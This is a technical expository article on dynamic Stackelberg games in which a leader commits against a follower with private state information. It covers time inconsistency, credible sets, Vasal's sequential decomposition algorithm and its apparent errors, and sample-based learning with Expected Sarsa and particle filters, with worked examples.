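Suppose the leader has announced the 5.03 plan and sees A2 in the first period. It now knows that the state is 0. Keeping its promise of D2 earns it 3, but switching to the mixture would earn it 11/3. The follower has already made the choice that the promise was meant to influence, so the leader no longer benefits from keeping it.

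If the switch took the follower by surprise, the leader's total would be 5.23. But a follower who expects the switch will not play A2. At q = 13/15 the state 0 follower prefers A1 in the current period, and only the leader's promise made A2 worth playing. The follower therefore plays A1 in both states, the leader learns nothing, and its total is 3.93. Playing D1 throughout would have given it 4.00, so a leader whose promises are not believed should not open with q = 13/15.

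Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best at the start but the leader would choose differently if they reconsidered it later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea central to economics in 1977. In one of their examples, the government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it would like to announce that it will never pay for flood defences. But once the houses are there, building the defences is the best choice. People expect this, so they build there.

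Control theorists had met the problem a few years earlier. Zheng, Basar and Cruz (1984) trace the dynamic version of Stackelberg's idea to work that includes Simaan and Cruz (1973), *On the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*. In that version the leader announces its strategy in advance and can enforce it. Simaan and Cruz also introduced a period-by-period alternative, the feedback Stackelberg solution, which they took up in a second paper that year, *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*. Basar, Haurie and Ricci (1985) recall that an example in that early work showed that the feedback solution need not leave the leader better off. The power to commit to a mixed strategy never hurts the leader in a single period, but it can over several periods because the leader cannot promise not to use it later.

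Time inconsistency can arise even when both players see the state. *When the Correct Model Fails* gives an example where the state is a single number that tends to grow unless the players push it back towards zero. Each player is penalized for its own effort and for the number's distance from zero. The leader announces five controls at the start, and the last two are 0.19 and 0.12, so it plans to do almost nothing at the end and leave the pushing to the follower. When it solves the problem again with two controls to go, it chooses −1.06 and −0.30. By the paper's figures, the leader's loss from that point on would be about 203 under the original plan and is about 51 under the new one. By then the follower has already worked hard in the early periods because it expected little help from the leader.

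*When the Correct Model Fails* also distinguishes two tests that could both be called period-by-period commitment. The weaker test checks, after each history, whether the leader could do better by changing only its current choice, with later play held fixed. The stricter test allows the leader to change everything from that point on. In the running example, no strategy passes the stricter test, because only the 5.03 plan passes it at the start and that plan fails in period 2. Vasal's written definition is close to the stricter test, since it compares the leader's strategy with every alternative for the rest of the game, but the algorithm varies only the current period's probabilities. The 4.70 strategy is an equilibrium in the sense that it passes the weaker test.

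A leader can pass the weaker test and still have a much higher cost than it could achieve. In a second numerical case in *When the Correct Model Fails*, the leader makes a new commitment in each of eight periods. With a correct model of the follower, its total cost is 347.2. A leader who wrongly thinks that the follower cares far more about the state, and minds effort less, hardly acts at all. The real follower makes up for some of the missing effort, and the leader's total cost is only 299.4. The mistake has the same effect as a binding promise to stay passive, which the leader with the correct model could not make.

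### Why working backwards fails

The usual way to solve a game with many periods is backward induction, which solves the last period first, then the one before it given that solution, and so on back to the start. This works when the leader commits one period at a time, because in each later period it will do whatever is best for it then. Under full commitment, backward induction can give wrong answers. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre et al., 2025) shows this with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue.

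| Who stops the game | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follower, at move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leader, at move 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Follower, at move 4 | 2 | 4 |

At move 4 the follower stops. At move 3 the leader therefore stops, since stopping gives it 3 and going on gives it 2. The follower foresees this and stops at move 2, where stopping gives it 2 and going on gives it 1. At move 1 the leader gets 1 from stopping and 0 from going on, so it ends the game immediately.

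A leader who could commit to going on at both of its moves would get 2, because the follower would then wait for its payoff of 4. The leader can do even better by stopping at move 3 with probability 2/3. The follower then expects 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 from going on at move 2, the same as it gets by stopping, and ties are broken in the leader's favor. The leader therefore expects 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 ≈ 2.67, the value Dibangoye and colleagues report for the four-move game.

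Backward induction fails because the leader's choice at move 3 also affects what happens at move 2. Stopping at move 3 is worth 3 when considered alone, but it is worth nothing as part of an announced plan because the follower never lets the game reach move 3. Dibangoye and colleagues prove more generally that a planner who improves the leader's strategy one period at a time can get stuck on a strategy far from the best, even when the planner knows the follower's true long-run values.

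Their remedy is to plan forwards and keep track of everything the follower might have done up to that point. They call this record a credible set. It contains every outcome that the follower's replies could have produced under the rules the leader has announced so far, along with each player's accumulated payoff in each outcome. The aim is to cover all rational replies, but the formal definition includes every reply, because which ones are rational depends on rules the leader has not yet chosen. For example, whether it made sense for the follower to go on at move 2 depends on the leader's rule for move 3.

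In the centipede game, if the leader goes on at move 1, the set after move 2 contains two outcomes. Either the game has ended with payoffs (0, 2), where the leader's payoff is listed first, or it is still running. If the leader announces that it will stop at move 3, the final set contains (0, 2) and (3, 1). The follower prefers (0, 2), so the leader gets 0. If the leader announces that it will go on, the final set includes (0, 2) and (2, 4). The follower prefers (2, 4), so the leader gets 2. The planner picks the follower's preferred outcome only at the end, when the leader's whole strategy is in place.

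Dibangoye and colleagues prove that a planner loses nothing by treating credible sets as the states of an ordinary one-player planning problem. The number of sets grows quickly, so their program samples some and approximates the rest. On five standard test games, they compared it with backward induction and with a version whose leader looks only at the current state. The table gives the leader's value over six periods.

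| Game | Planner using credible sets and history | Same planner, leader's rule uses current state only | Backward induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 4.67 | 4.67 | 1 |
| Match | 0 | −2000 | −2000 |
| Patrolling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dec-Tiger | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| MABC | 5.93 | 5.93 | 5.93 |

In Match, the follower can gain a little in a way that makes the leader lose a lot. A leader that remembers the follower's past actions can deter this by threatening to punish it later, but a leader whose rule depends only on the current state cannot, even with the same planner. In Centipede, the state already records how far the game has gone, so memory doesn't help the leader.

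Committing once and committing again each period tie in Patrolling, Dec-Tiger and MABC, where the players' interests are either fully opposed or fully aligned. Patrolling is a zero-sum game between a guard and an attacker. In Dec-Tiger two players have to agree on which door to open, and in MABC two senders have to share a radio channel. Promises are useful when interests overlap in part, as they do in the security example. In the three tied games, the extra planning only adds computing time. On MABC, the full method took 208.6 seconds and backward induction took 0.09. Listing all strategies instead is infeasible, since a single player in Centipede has 2 to the power 1111 deterministic strategies over four periods.

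Dibangoye and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard when the leader's rule must be deterministic and depend only on the current state. In their proof, the follower first chooses whether to take part. If it refuses, the leader falls just short of its target. The leader therefore needs a rule that reaches the target and leaves the follower at least as well off as refusing would. Finding one is as hard as finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once.

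Both players see the state in all of this work, so the leader never has to infer it and the follower has no private information about it. Credible sets therefore do not yet solve the game in which only the follower sees the state. Dibangoye and colleagues mention partially observed games as a possible extension.

### Keeping account of promises

When the state is hidden, the leader can summarise its history in the common belief, but under full commitment the belief alone doesn't determine its action. In the 5.03 plan, the leader is certain of state 0 after A2 and plays D2 because it promised to do so earlier. A leader starting a new one-period game with the same belief would play the mixture.

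Economists who study long contracts deal with this by including the follower's promised utility in the state. Promised utility is the total future payoff that the leader owes the follower. Each period, the leader chooses today's terms and the amounts it will owe tomorrow, which it must then deliver. The leader does not need to track the rest of the history.

One number is enough if the follower's private information is fresh each period, because a follower who misled the leader yesterday is in the same position today as one who didn't. *A Recursive Formulation for Repeated Agency with History Dependence* (Phelan and Fernandes, 1999) shows that when private information is linked over time, the leader needs an extra condition, called threat keeping. The leader has to keep track of what the follower will get if it told the truth and what it will get if it lied.

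The running example is the extreme case, because the state never changes. After A1, the fully committed leader must give a state 1 follower 2 and ensure that a state 0 follower who has imitated state 1 gets no more than 1. After A2, it must give a state 0 follower 2, and the same commitment would give a state 1 follower 1. The follower's first-period incentives depend on all four numbers, so with two states the leader has to keep track of a pair of values alongside its belief, and with ten states it would need ten values.

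Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, study the problem of computing such plans. In their model, a principal commits to a rule for the whole game without ever seeing the state. An agent sees the state and reports it, truthfully or not, and the principal then acts. Their example is a company that sets a research group's pay and size each year based on the group's own reports. If good reports bring higher pay, the group will always report good progress. If bad reports bring permission to hire, it may report bad progress to grow.

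For a small number of periods, Zhang and Conitzer find the best rule with one linear programme. Its variables are the probabilities of reaching each history and taking each action there. Its constraints ensure that the agent can never gain by misreporting once and telling the truth afterwards, and Zhang and Conitzer prove that the agent then can't gain from more elaborate lies either. The programme soon becomes too large, because even with two states and two actions there are over a million histories after ten periods.

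Zhang and Conitzer prove that when the horizon can be long, it is NP-hard to guarantee the principal any fixed share above 7/8 of the best payoff. Restricting the principal to rules without memory does not help, because the best such rule is just as hard to approximate and can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of what the best rule overall earns. The leader–follower game under full commitment is at least as hard. A report can be treated as a follower action that affects no payoffs, so Zhang and Conitzer's problem becomes a leader–follower game in which the follower reports and the leader acts in alternating periods.

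The problem is hard partly because the follower cares about future payoffs. When the follower is myopic, Zhang and Conitzer find an optimal rule that depends only on the time, the last state and action, and the current report. Their algorithm computes this rule backwards from the last period, and its running time is linear in the number of periods.

They also ran simulations on randomly generated problems with two states and two actions. When the principal and agent had opposite interests, a principal who ignored the agent's incentives earned about 75% of what it would have earned with an honest agent. This rose to about 85% when their interests were unrelated. The best committed rules earned about 95%. Patient agents were worse for the principal than myopic ones when interests were strongly opposed, but better once the correlation between the players' interests rose above about −0.25. The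 running example, where a fully committed leader does better against the farsighted follower, fits this pattern.

### Which notion fits a leader who cannot bind its later self

The case for period-by-period commitment is that if nothing forces the leader to keep a promise, the follower should expect it to do what suits it when the time comes. For example, police managers who plan patrols monthly will look at the previous month's incidents before drawing up the next schedule, so a burglar who anticipates this will not believe a promise that they will later want to break. Predicting 5.03 for a leader that is free to break its promises means assuming that the follower plans ahead but still believes promises the leader will want to break.

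One objection is that the period-by-period leader is already keeping promises. When it announces D1 with probability 3/5, it would do better to play D1 for certain once the follower has settled on an action. The theory assumes that it resists this temptation but would give in tomorrow to a very similar one, to break a promise made today. Cheating on a mixture is also hard to detect, because a single D1 is consistent with the announced probabilities, whereas a single D1 would expose a leader that had promised D2 for certain. A follower might therefore reasonably find the promise about tomorrow more believable than the announced mixture.

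A leader might keep its word without being forced to because it wants to protect its reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) gives two conditions under which reputation alone secures a long-lived player its full Stackelberg payoff as the only Markov equilibrium payoff. The first is that the long-lived player is patient enough that some equilibrium of the repeated game sustains the Stackelberg action. The second is that the short-lived players act alike whenever they hold the same beliefs about the long-lived player's rationality. These conditions fit a police force that will face thousands of burglars better than they fit a two-period game. In the running example, the leader has to carry out its promise in the last period, when it no longer has a reputation to protect.

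Many real leaders lie between the two extremes because they can break a promise but face a penalty for it, such as a contract fine or public embarrassment. Suppose that breaking the promise lowers the leader's second-period payoff by c. After A2, moving from a promised probability r to the mixture gains the leader 2/3 − r, so the follower can trust any promise for which this gain is at most c. The leader's best total is then 4.70 + c/2 until c reaches 2/3, where the total is 5.03. The leader never incurs the penalty, but even a small one raises its total, so a leader who can choose should prefer a larger penalty, up to c = 2/3.

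The period-by-period notion better describes a leader that cannot bind itself, and such a leader could earn 5.03 if it became able to. The distinction also matters when training a leader by computer. If the simulated followers believe every announcement, training will favour the 5.03 plan, but that plan's opening earns at most 3.93 against followers who expect the leader to revise its plans.

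## Computing the equilibrium when the model is known

A leader who commits one period at a time can solve the game backwards, because no earlier promise restricts what it does later. Since the leader does not see the state, Vasal's sequential decomposition algorithm works with the common belief about the state, finding what the leader should announce and how the follower will reply for every period and every such belief.

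### The backward and forward passes

The algorithm computes two values for each period t. V_t(π) is the leader's expected total reward from period t onwards when the common belief is π, and W_t(π, x) is the follower's when the common belief is π and the state is x. The version below, from Mishra and colleagues, is for a leader with no private state.

1. Set V and W to zero for the period after the last one, whatever the belief.
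2. Go to the last period. For each belief and each commitment the leader could announce, find the follower's reply. This is a prescription that, in every state, gives the follower the highest sum of its current payoff and δ times its stored value for the next period.
3. Choose the commitment that gives the leader the highest expected sum of its current payoff and δ times its own stored value, taking into account that each commitment brings its own reply.
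4. Store the chosen commitment, the reply and both players' values. Then repeat steps 2 and 3 for the period before, and so on back to period 1.

A forward pass then turns these stored solutions into strategies. The players start from the initial belief, look up the commitment and prescription for it, and act on them. They then update the belief by Bayes' rule from the actions they have both seen, and look up the entry for the new belief. The backward pass has to cover every belief because it runs before anyone knows which ones will occur.

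### Why the follower's reply is a fixed point

In an ordinary decision problem, the follower could carry out step 2 by adding today's payoff to the stored value of wherever each action leads, then comparing the totals. In this game, an action leads to a new belief, which depends on the prescription the leader thinks the follower is using. The follower therefore can't find its best prescription without knowing the next beliefs, which themselves depend on that prescription.

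The reply therefore has to satisfy an equation in which it appears on both sides. Let π′(γ, d, a) be the belief after actions d and a when the leader expects prescription γ. Then γ is a reply to the leader's commitment if, in each state x,

γ(· | x) is a choice of g that maximises E[ F(x, d, a) + δ W_{t+1}(π′(γ, d, a), x′) ]

where d comes from the leader's commitment, a from g, and x′ is the next state. A follower who considers deviating can change g, and so change which action it takes. It cannot change γ inside the belief, because the leader goes on reading actions in the way it expected to. A prescription that solves the equation is a fixed point: if the leader expects it, the follower wants to use it.

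Vasal and Berry (2022), in *Master Equation for Discrete-Time Stackelberg Mean Field Games with single leader*, face the same circularity with infinitely many followers. In one of their examples, the followers are computers that are more likely to catch an infection when a larger share is already infected, and the leader sets the price of a repair. One computer is too small to affect the infected share, but whether it should pay for a repair depends on what the others do. The infected share is public, so a leader without a private state needs no belief. In the cases they solve, every computer ends up healthy.

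### The last two periods by hand

In the last period the stored values are all zero, so the belief after the action doesn't matter and there is no circularity. The follower gives its one-period reply, so in the running example the algorithm stores the one-period solution, where p is the probability of state 1.

| Belief | Leader's commitment | Follower's reply | V (leader) | W (state 0 follower) | W (state 1 follower) |
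|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p up to 5/8 | D1 with probability 2/3 | A2 in state 0, A1 in state 1 | 11/3 − 5p/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| p above 5/8 | D1 for certain | A1 in both states | 2 + p | 1 | 2 |

At p = 5/8, where the leader is indifferent between the two commitments, the follower's value jumps up by 1/3 in both states.

One period earlier, the jump makes the follower's problem circular, because its best reply depends on the reply the leader expects. In the two-period game already solved, a state 0 follower that imitates state 1 gets a later gain, with a present value of 0.2, only if the leader expects it to play A1 with probability below 3/5. The table lists the replies that are best for the follower when the leader expects them.

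| Leader's probability q of D1 | State 0 follower's reply | Leader's two-period total |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 and up to 3/5 | A2 | 3.5 + 2q, at most 4.70 |
| Between 3/5 and 2/3 | none is consistent | – |
| 2/3 | A1 with probability 3/5 or more | at most 3.93 |
| Above 2/3 | A1 | 2.2 + 2q, at most 4.20 |

In the second row, where q = 0.63, playing A1 lowers the state 0 follower's current payoff by 0.11. If the leader expects A1 to be rare, playing it brings a gain of 0.2 next period, so the follower would always play it. If the leader expects A1 to be common, playing it brings no gain, so the follower would never play it. So no expectation the leader could hold turns out to be correct.

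The algorithm has nothing to enter for these commitments, but this gap does not affect the result in this example. If the leader could toss a public coin between its two equally good commitments at a belief of 5/8, the gap would close, with the follower playing A1 with probability 3/5. The leader would earn 2.6 + 2q, which is less than 3.93 throughout the gap. So q = 3/5 is still best, and the forward pass gives the same 4.70 strategy as the earlier calculation.

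### What the two theorems guarantee

In Theorem 1, Vasal states that the strategies from the two passes form a Stackelberg perfect equilibrium. The follower's half of the proof is standard dynamic programming. Because the leader updates the belief from the expected prescription and the public actions, a follower who has deviated faces the same future as any other follower with the same belief and state. This makes the stored value W the most the follower can get from the next period onwards, so it is enough to check that the follower can't gain by deviating in a single period.

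The leader's half of the theorem is less secure. Read literally, it covers every alternative strategy the leader could use for the rest of the game, and the 5.03 plan is a counterexample. In the proof, Vasal first lets the leader change its current commitment and finds the follower's reply, then replaces the leader's later strategy with an arbitrary one but keeps the same reply. A farsighted follower's current reply, however, depends on what the leader will do later. A weaker form of the theorem does hold, in which the leader may change only its current commitment.

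Conversely, Theorem 2 shows that if a perfect equilibrium exists in which both players' behaviour depends on the past only through the common belief, then the recursion can produce it and the equations have a solution in every period. But when the equations have several solutions at some belief, the choice among them changes the values stored there, which changes the problem in every earlier period. Finding all the equilibria would require following every choice.

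### Why an equilibrium may not exist

Theorem 2 begins with "if" because such an equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist. Vasal introduces the central equation with "if it exists", and Vasal and Berry leave the conditions for existence to future work.

Under full commitment, a best plan exists whenever the periods, states and actions are finite and ties are broken in the leader's favour. The perfect version requires the leader's strategy to be optimal after every history, including those that its own strategy rules out. The algorithm therefore fixes each later choice before it reaches the earlier ones, and that choice may jump as the belief crosses a threshold, as it does at 5/8. A small change in the leader's expectations can then cause a large change in the follower's incentives, and an equation like the one at q = 0.63 may have no solution. In another game, the leader's best commitment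 could lie in the gap where no solution exists, or the leader's payoff could keep rising towards an edge where the follower stops giving the reply that favours the leader.

Amy Greenwald, a computer scientist at Brown University, and co-authors prove that zero-sum stochastic games always have a Markov perfect Stackelberg equilibrium, in which strategies depend only on the current state, even where a Nash equilibrium may not exist. One reason these games differ from non-zero-sum games is that when a zero-sum follower is indifferent between two actions, the leader is too, so a switch by the follower cannot suddenly lower the leader's payoff. In the security example, such a switch lowers the leader's payoff by 2.

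### What "linear in time" leaves out

In the abstract of the first version, Vasal (2020) describes the gain as a reduction in complexity from double exponential to linear in the number of periods. Doubling the length of the game doubles the number of problems to solve, whereas the number of strategies grows double exponentially. In the running example, the leader faces 262,144 possible histories by period 10, but the recursion solves the problem at the same set of beliefs in period 10 as in any other period.

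The set of possible beliefs is infinite, because a belief can be any probability between 0 and 1. Mishra and colleagues solve the problem on a grid of beliefs and interpolate linearly between grid points. This takes little computation with two states, but the grid grows quickly as states are added.

| Number of states | Grid points at steps of 0.1 | Grid points at steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 101 |
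| 3 | 66 | 5,151 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 4,598,126 |
| 10 | 92,378 | about 4.3 trillion |

At each grid point, the program must search over the leader's commitments and solve the follower's equation for each one. In the last period, this problem is the one-period game against a follower of unknown type, which is NP-hard when there are many types. The recursion therefore avoids computation that grows exponentially with the length of the game, but the problem remains hard when there are many hidden states.

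Interpolating on a grid can also hide the kind of gap described above. With steps of 0.1, the state 0 follower's last-period value is 2/3 at p = 0.6 and 1 at p = 0.7. Interpolation connects these values with a sloping line, but the true value jumps. At q = 0.63, a program using this line will report that the state 0 follower plays A1 with probability 0.53, although the exact game has no consistent reply there. A finer grid makes the slope steeper but never removes it, so a programmer should check a computed solution against the follower's incentives in the exact game.

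The recursion's computation can grow linearly with the horizon, despite the hardness results for long games under full commitment, because it doesn't optimize over promises about future play.

### A reply that moves and a reply that stays put

Anyone programming the algorithm from Vasal's revised paper runs into a problem with its central equation. In step 3, the leader compares commitments, and the follower should reply to each one separately. But equation (15), for games with a last period, has the follower reply to the leader's equilibrium commitment, so the reply doesn't change when the leader tries a different commitment in the maximisation. Equation (26), for games with no last period, does have the follower reply to whichever commitment the leader is trying.

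In the running example, the two equations have very different solutions.

When the follower's reply is held fixed, the leader plays its dominant action D1 at every belief and in every period, because its action does not affect later beliefs. The follower always answers A1. This is the no-commitment solution, and it has a value of 4.00 over two periods.

When the follower's response can change with the leader's strategy, the solution is the 4.70 strategy. An equation that holds the response fixed removes the whole benefit of commitment.

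The fixed reply is almost certainly a misprint. The follower replies to the alternative strategy in Vasal's definition of the equilibrium, in the statement of Theorem 1 and in the proofs. It also does so in the corresponding equations in the papers by Mishra and colleagues and by Vasal and Berry.

A further difficulty is that the published numerical solution matches neither version. Vasal reports that the equilibrium strategies in the security example are pure, meaning that nobody randomises, and that they jump at certain beliefs. With the reply fixed, the strategies would be pure but would not jump, because the players would use D1 and A1 at every belief. With the reply moving, the leader would randomise at low beliefs.

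The axes of the plots suggest the same conclusion. A leader who is sure of state 0 would play the 2/3 mixture in every period, so the state 0 follower would get 2/3 each time, or at most 1.67 in total even in an infinite-horizon game with δ = 0.6. But the axis for that follower's utility starts at 2. The leader would earn 9.17 in the infinite-horizon game, but the axis for its utility stops at 7.5.

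A remark by Mishra and colleagues may explain this. They write of the leader's maximisation that "it is a known fact that this results in pure strategies", and their program picks the action with the highest value. This would be right if the follower's reply didn't depend on the leader's probabilities, because the leader's payoff would then be linear in q and its maximum would lie at one end. When the reply changes with q, the payoff is piecewise linear with jumps, and its maximum can lie at a jump, such as q = 2/3.

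If the leader compared only D1 and D2 in the one-period game, it would switch from D2 to D1 at p = 1/3, and the follower would switch from A2 to A1 in both states at the same belief. These strategies are pure and jump together, which fits Vasal's description. The leader would earn 3 when sure of state 0 and 2.5 at even odds, compared with 11/3 and 2.83 from the mixture. If this is how Vasal produced the plots, they show the best pure commitment rather than the equilibrium that the theory defines, and reproducing them does not show that a learning program can find the mixed equilibrium.

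### Games without a last period

A patrol has no obvious final night, so Vasal also gives a version for games that go on for ever. Payoffs must be bounded and must not change with time. There is no last period to start from, so the algorithm looks for a single pair of functions, V(π) and W(π, x), such that if the players expect these values from tomorrow onwards, solving today's problem gives the same values. The resulting strategies depend only on the current belief, not on the date.

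Without an end date, it is harder for the leader to get the follower to reveal the state. A state 0 follower that reveals itself faces the 2/3 mixture forever and gets 5/3 in total. If it instead convinces the leader that the state is 1, it faces D1 forever and gets 5/2. Discounted by one period, its gain from misleading the leader is 0.5, compared with 0.2 in the two-period game. To make the follower reveal itself immediately, the leader has to lower its first probability of D1 from 3/5 to 1/2. When the two states are equally likely, the leader gets 7.50 from starting this way and then playing its best reply to what it learns, compared with 6.25 from playing D1 in every period.

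Theorem 3 states that the infinite-horizon version also yields a perfect equilibrium. Vasal omits the proof, saying it resembles the usual extension in control theory. For a single decision-maker, that extension works because each repetition of the backward step shrinks any error in the stored values by a factor of δ. The argument does not carry over directly to this game, because near p = 5/8 a tiny error in the leader's values can change its commitment, which changes the follower's value by 1/3. Repeating the backward step may therefore not converge.

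One practical alternative is to cut the game off after a finite number of periods, and Dibangoye and colleagues give a formula for how many are needed. If no reward exceeds m in size, the periods after ℓ are worth at most ε in total once δ to the power ℓ is no more than (1 − δ)ε/m. In the running example, m is 4 and δ is 0.6, so 14 periods are enough for an error of 0.01. The bound applies to the payoff from a given pair of strategies, but it doesn't guarantee that the shortened game's equilibrium is close to an equilibrium of the endless game, because a follower near indifference may change its reply for a very small future gain.

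### A different answer to the "beeps" problem

Vasal's other example tests the method on a problem that the economist Jeffrey Ely solved in his 2017 paper *Beeps*. In this problem, only the leader sees the state. The state starts at 0, moves to 1 with a fixed probability each period, and then stays there. It could represent whether an email has arrived while a worker is busy. The leader sends signals about the state and earns 1 in each period when the follower's belief that the state is 1 is at most a threshold p*. The follower cannot affect the state, so it only updates its belief.

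Vasal and Ely compute different utilities for the leader. Vasal explains that Ely averages over the leader's private state, which gives an ordinary optimisation problem, whereas the recursion requires the leader's choice to be best given each state separately, which leads to a fixed-point equation.

The difference affects the result as well as the method. Suppose the follower's belief in state 1 is 0.6 and the threshold is 1/2. A leader who commits to a signalling rule can stay quiet whenever the state is 0 and two-thirds of the time when it is 1. Silence then has probability 0.8 and leaves the belief at exactly 1/2, so the leader's expected payoff is 0.8. The state-by-state condition rules out this rule, because a leader who knows the state is 1 would rather always stay quiet, since silence earns it 1 and a beep earns it nothing. But if the leader always stayed quiet, silence would carry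 no information, the belief would stay at 0.6, and the leader would earn nothing.

Vasal's equation holds the meaning of each signal fixed while the leader decides what to send, so the leader cannot commit to a signalling rule. Ely's leader gets its advantage from being able to commit to one. As printed, the general algorithm is therefore unreliable for a leader with private information to reveal. When only the follower sees the state, the leader has no private state to condition on and its actions reveal nothing about the state, so averaging and conditioning give the same equation.

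## Learning the equilibrium from a simulator

In the backward recursion, players use the transition probabilities to average over possible next states and to update the common belief after seeing a pair of actions. Mishra and colleagues study players who do not know these probabilities. They keep the recursion but replace both exact calculations with estimates from random samples. The samples come from a simulator, a program that takes a state and a pair of actions and returns a randomly drawn next state and both players' rewards. A learning rule called Expected Sarsa estimates the averages, and a particle filter updates the belief.

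### Estimating values from samples

Expected Sarsa belongs to a family of methods called temporal-difference learning, which correct an estimate using a later estimate instead of waiting for the final outcome. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, gives the example of a driver who leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later the driver is behind a slow truck and expects to need another 10. That makes 20 in total, so the estimate of 15 was probably too low. With a learning rate of 1/2, the driver moves it halfway, to 17.5, before reaching home.

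The learning rate α sets how far each new sample moves the old estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + δ × estimated value of what comes next)

The bracket is called the target. Q-values are estimates for state-action pairs, and the methods that learn them differ in how they value the next state. Suppose the player has two actions in the next state, with Q-values of 1 and 3, and takes the second three times in four. Sarsa uses the Q-value of the action the player takes, which is sometimes 1 and sometimes 3. Q-learning always uses the larger Q-value, 3. Expected Sarsa uses the average under the player's strategy, 2.5.

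Van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues, in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*, show that this averaging makes the updates less noisy, which allows a higher learning rate α. If nothing in the environment is random, the updates have no variance and α can be 1. *ES-C51* (2025) describes how the maximum in Q-learning can overestimate values.

In the leader–follower game, the next period's value is the average of the Q-values under the commitment and the prescription that the recursion has already chosen for that period. Taking the maximum over both players' actions would be wrong, because the players have different objectives. The recursion finishes period t + 1 before it starts period t, so the target stays fixed during learning. The learning rule therefore only takes a running average of samples.

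### Tracking the belief with particles

A particle filter represents a belief by a set of guesses about the state, called particles. If 300 of 1,000 particles are in state 1, the belief in state 1 is 0.3. The basic version, the bootstrap filter, draws each particle's next state from the simulator, weights each particle by how likely it makes the latest observation, and then resamples, which means drawing a new set of particles at random in proportion to the weights. Without resampling, as *Particle filters* (2013) explains, most of the particles soon end up far from the likely states and a few carry nearly all the weight.

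The bootstrap filter suits a learner because it needs only samples from the transition probabilities, not their values. *Data Assimilation* (2015) includes a proof that the filter converges to the correct belief as the number of particles grows. It works badly when the state has many dimensions, because the weights then vary so much that only a few particles have much weight, as described in *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024).

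In this game, the filter should weight the particles before moving them, because the observation is the follower's action, which was a response to the old state. In an ordinary tracking problem, the filter moves the particles first because the observation measures the new position. Mishra and colleagues' belief formula accounts for this difference, but the filter they print moves the particles first and computes the weights from the new states.

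Suppose the state switches with probability 0.9, the leader initially believes the two states are equally likely, and the follower plays A2 in state 0 and A1 in state 1. If the leader sees A1, it can infer that the old state was 1, so the new state is 1 with probability only 0.1.

| Step order, with 1,000 particles | After the first step | After the second step | Belief in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
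| Weight by the old state, then move | 1,000 particles in state 1 | about 100 in state 1, 900 in state 0 | 0.1 |
| Move, then weight by the new state | about 500 in each state | 1,000 in state 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the leader is certain of state 1 when it should be fairly sure of state 0. Swapping the steps fixes the filter, though the order doesn't matter if the state never changes.

Even a correct particle filter has random error. If the true belief is 0.6, a filter with 100 particles will estimate it above 5/8 about 30% of the time, and one with 1,000 particles about 5% of the time. In the one-period game, the leader changes its commitment at 5/8, so this error can change what the players do. Mishra and colleagues say only that they use a large number of particles.

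### Two nested algorithms

The outer algorithm works backwards from the last period and covers the belief with a grid. In each period it

1. estimates both players' Q-values for every belief on the grid, every prescription the leader might expect of the follower, and every pair of actions;
2. finds the follower's reply to each commitment the leader could announce, at each belief;
3. picks the commitment with the highest expected Q-value for the leader, given those replies;
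4. stores each player's value at that belief, which is the average of its Q-values under the chosen commitment and reply.

The inner algorithm does step 1. It fixes a belief and an expected prescription and passes repeatedly through all the action pairs. For each pair and each state, it gets a next state and the rewards from the simulator and runs the particle filter to get the next belief. It then looks up the stored value at that belief, interpolating between grid points, and updates the follower's Q-value. After going through the states, it updates the leader's Q-value for that pair.

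The follower's Q-value depends on the belief, the state, the actions and the prescription, which is included because the next belief depends on it. The leader's Q-value depends on the same things except the state, which the leader cannot see.

The program runs the filter separately for each player, since neither knows the model. With a finite number of particles, the two runs give slightly different results, so the players no longer share exactly the same belief.

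### One update by hand

Mishra and colleagues do not give a worked example of an update. The one below uses Vasal's two payoff tables, and the state switches with probability 0.9. In the first of two periods, the two states are equally likely, and the leader expects the follower to play A2 in state 0 and A1 in state 1.

Suppose the program is updating the follower's Q-value for state 0 and the actions D1 and A2. The follower's reward is 0. After A2 the leader will believe that the old state was 0, so next period it will put probability 0.9 on state 1 and play D1 for certain. If the simulator returns state 1, the follower will then earn 2, and the target is 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. With an old estimate of 1.00 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.02.

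One time in ten the simulator returns state 0 instead, and the target is 0.6. The correct Q-value is 1.14, the average of this target and the usual one, weighted by their probabilities. *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proves that the estimates of Expected Sarsa with a constant learning rate converge to a stable distribution, not to a single number. Here, at a rate of 0.1, the estimates vary around 1.14 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. A rate that shrinks as the samples accumulate would remove this variation. If the state never changes, the simulator always returns the same result and a single update with α = 1 is exact, as van Seijen and colleagues' result implies.

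The leader's update for the same two actions is wrong as printed. Mishra and colleagues average the leader's reward over the current belief about the state. When the two states are equally likely, D1 against A2 gives the leader 4 in state 0 and 2 in state 1, so the average is 3. But the leader expects A2 only in state 0, so the reward is 4 whenever this pair of actions occurs. The pseudocode also omits the discount factor, which the equation in the text includes.

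| Leader's target for D1 and A2 | Reward | Next period's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed equation | 3 | 0.6 × 2.9 | 4.74 |
| Printed pseudocode | 3 | 2.9 | 5.90 |
| Reward weighted by what the action reveals | 4 | 0.6 × 2.9 | 5.74 |

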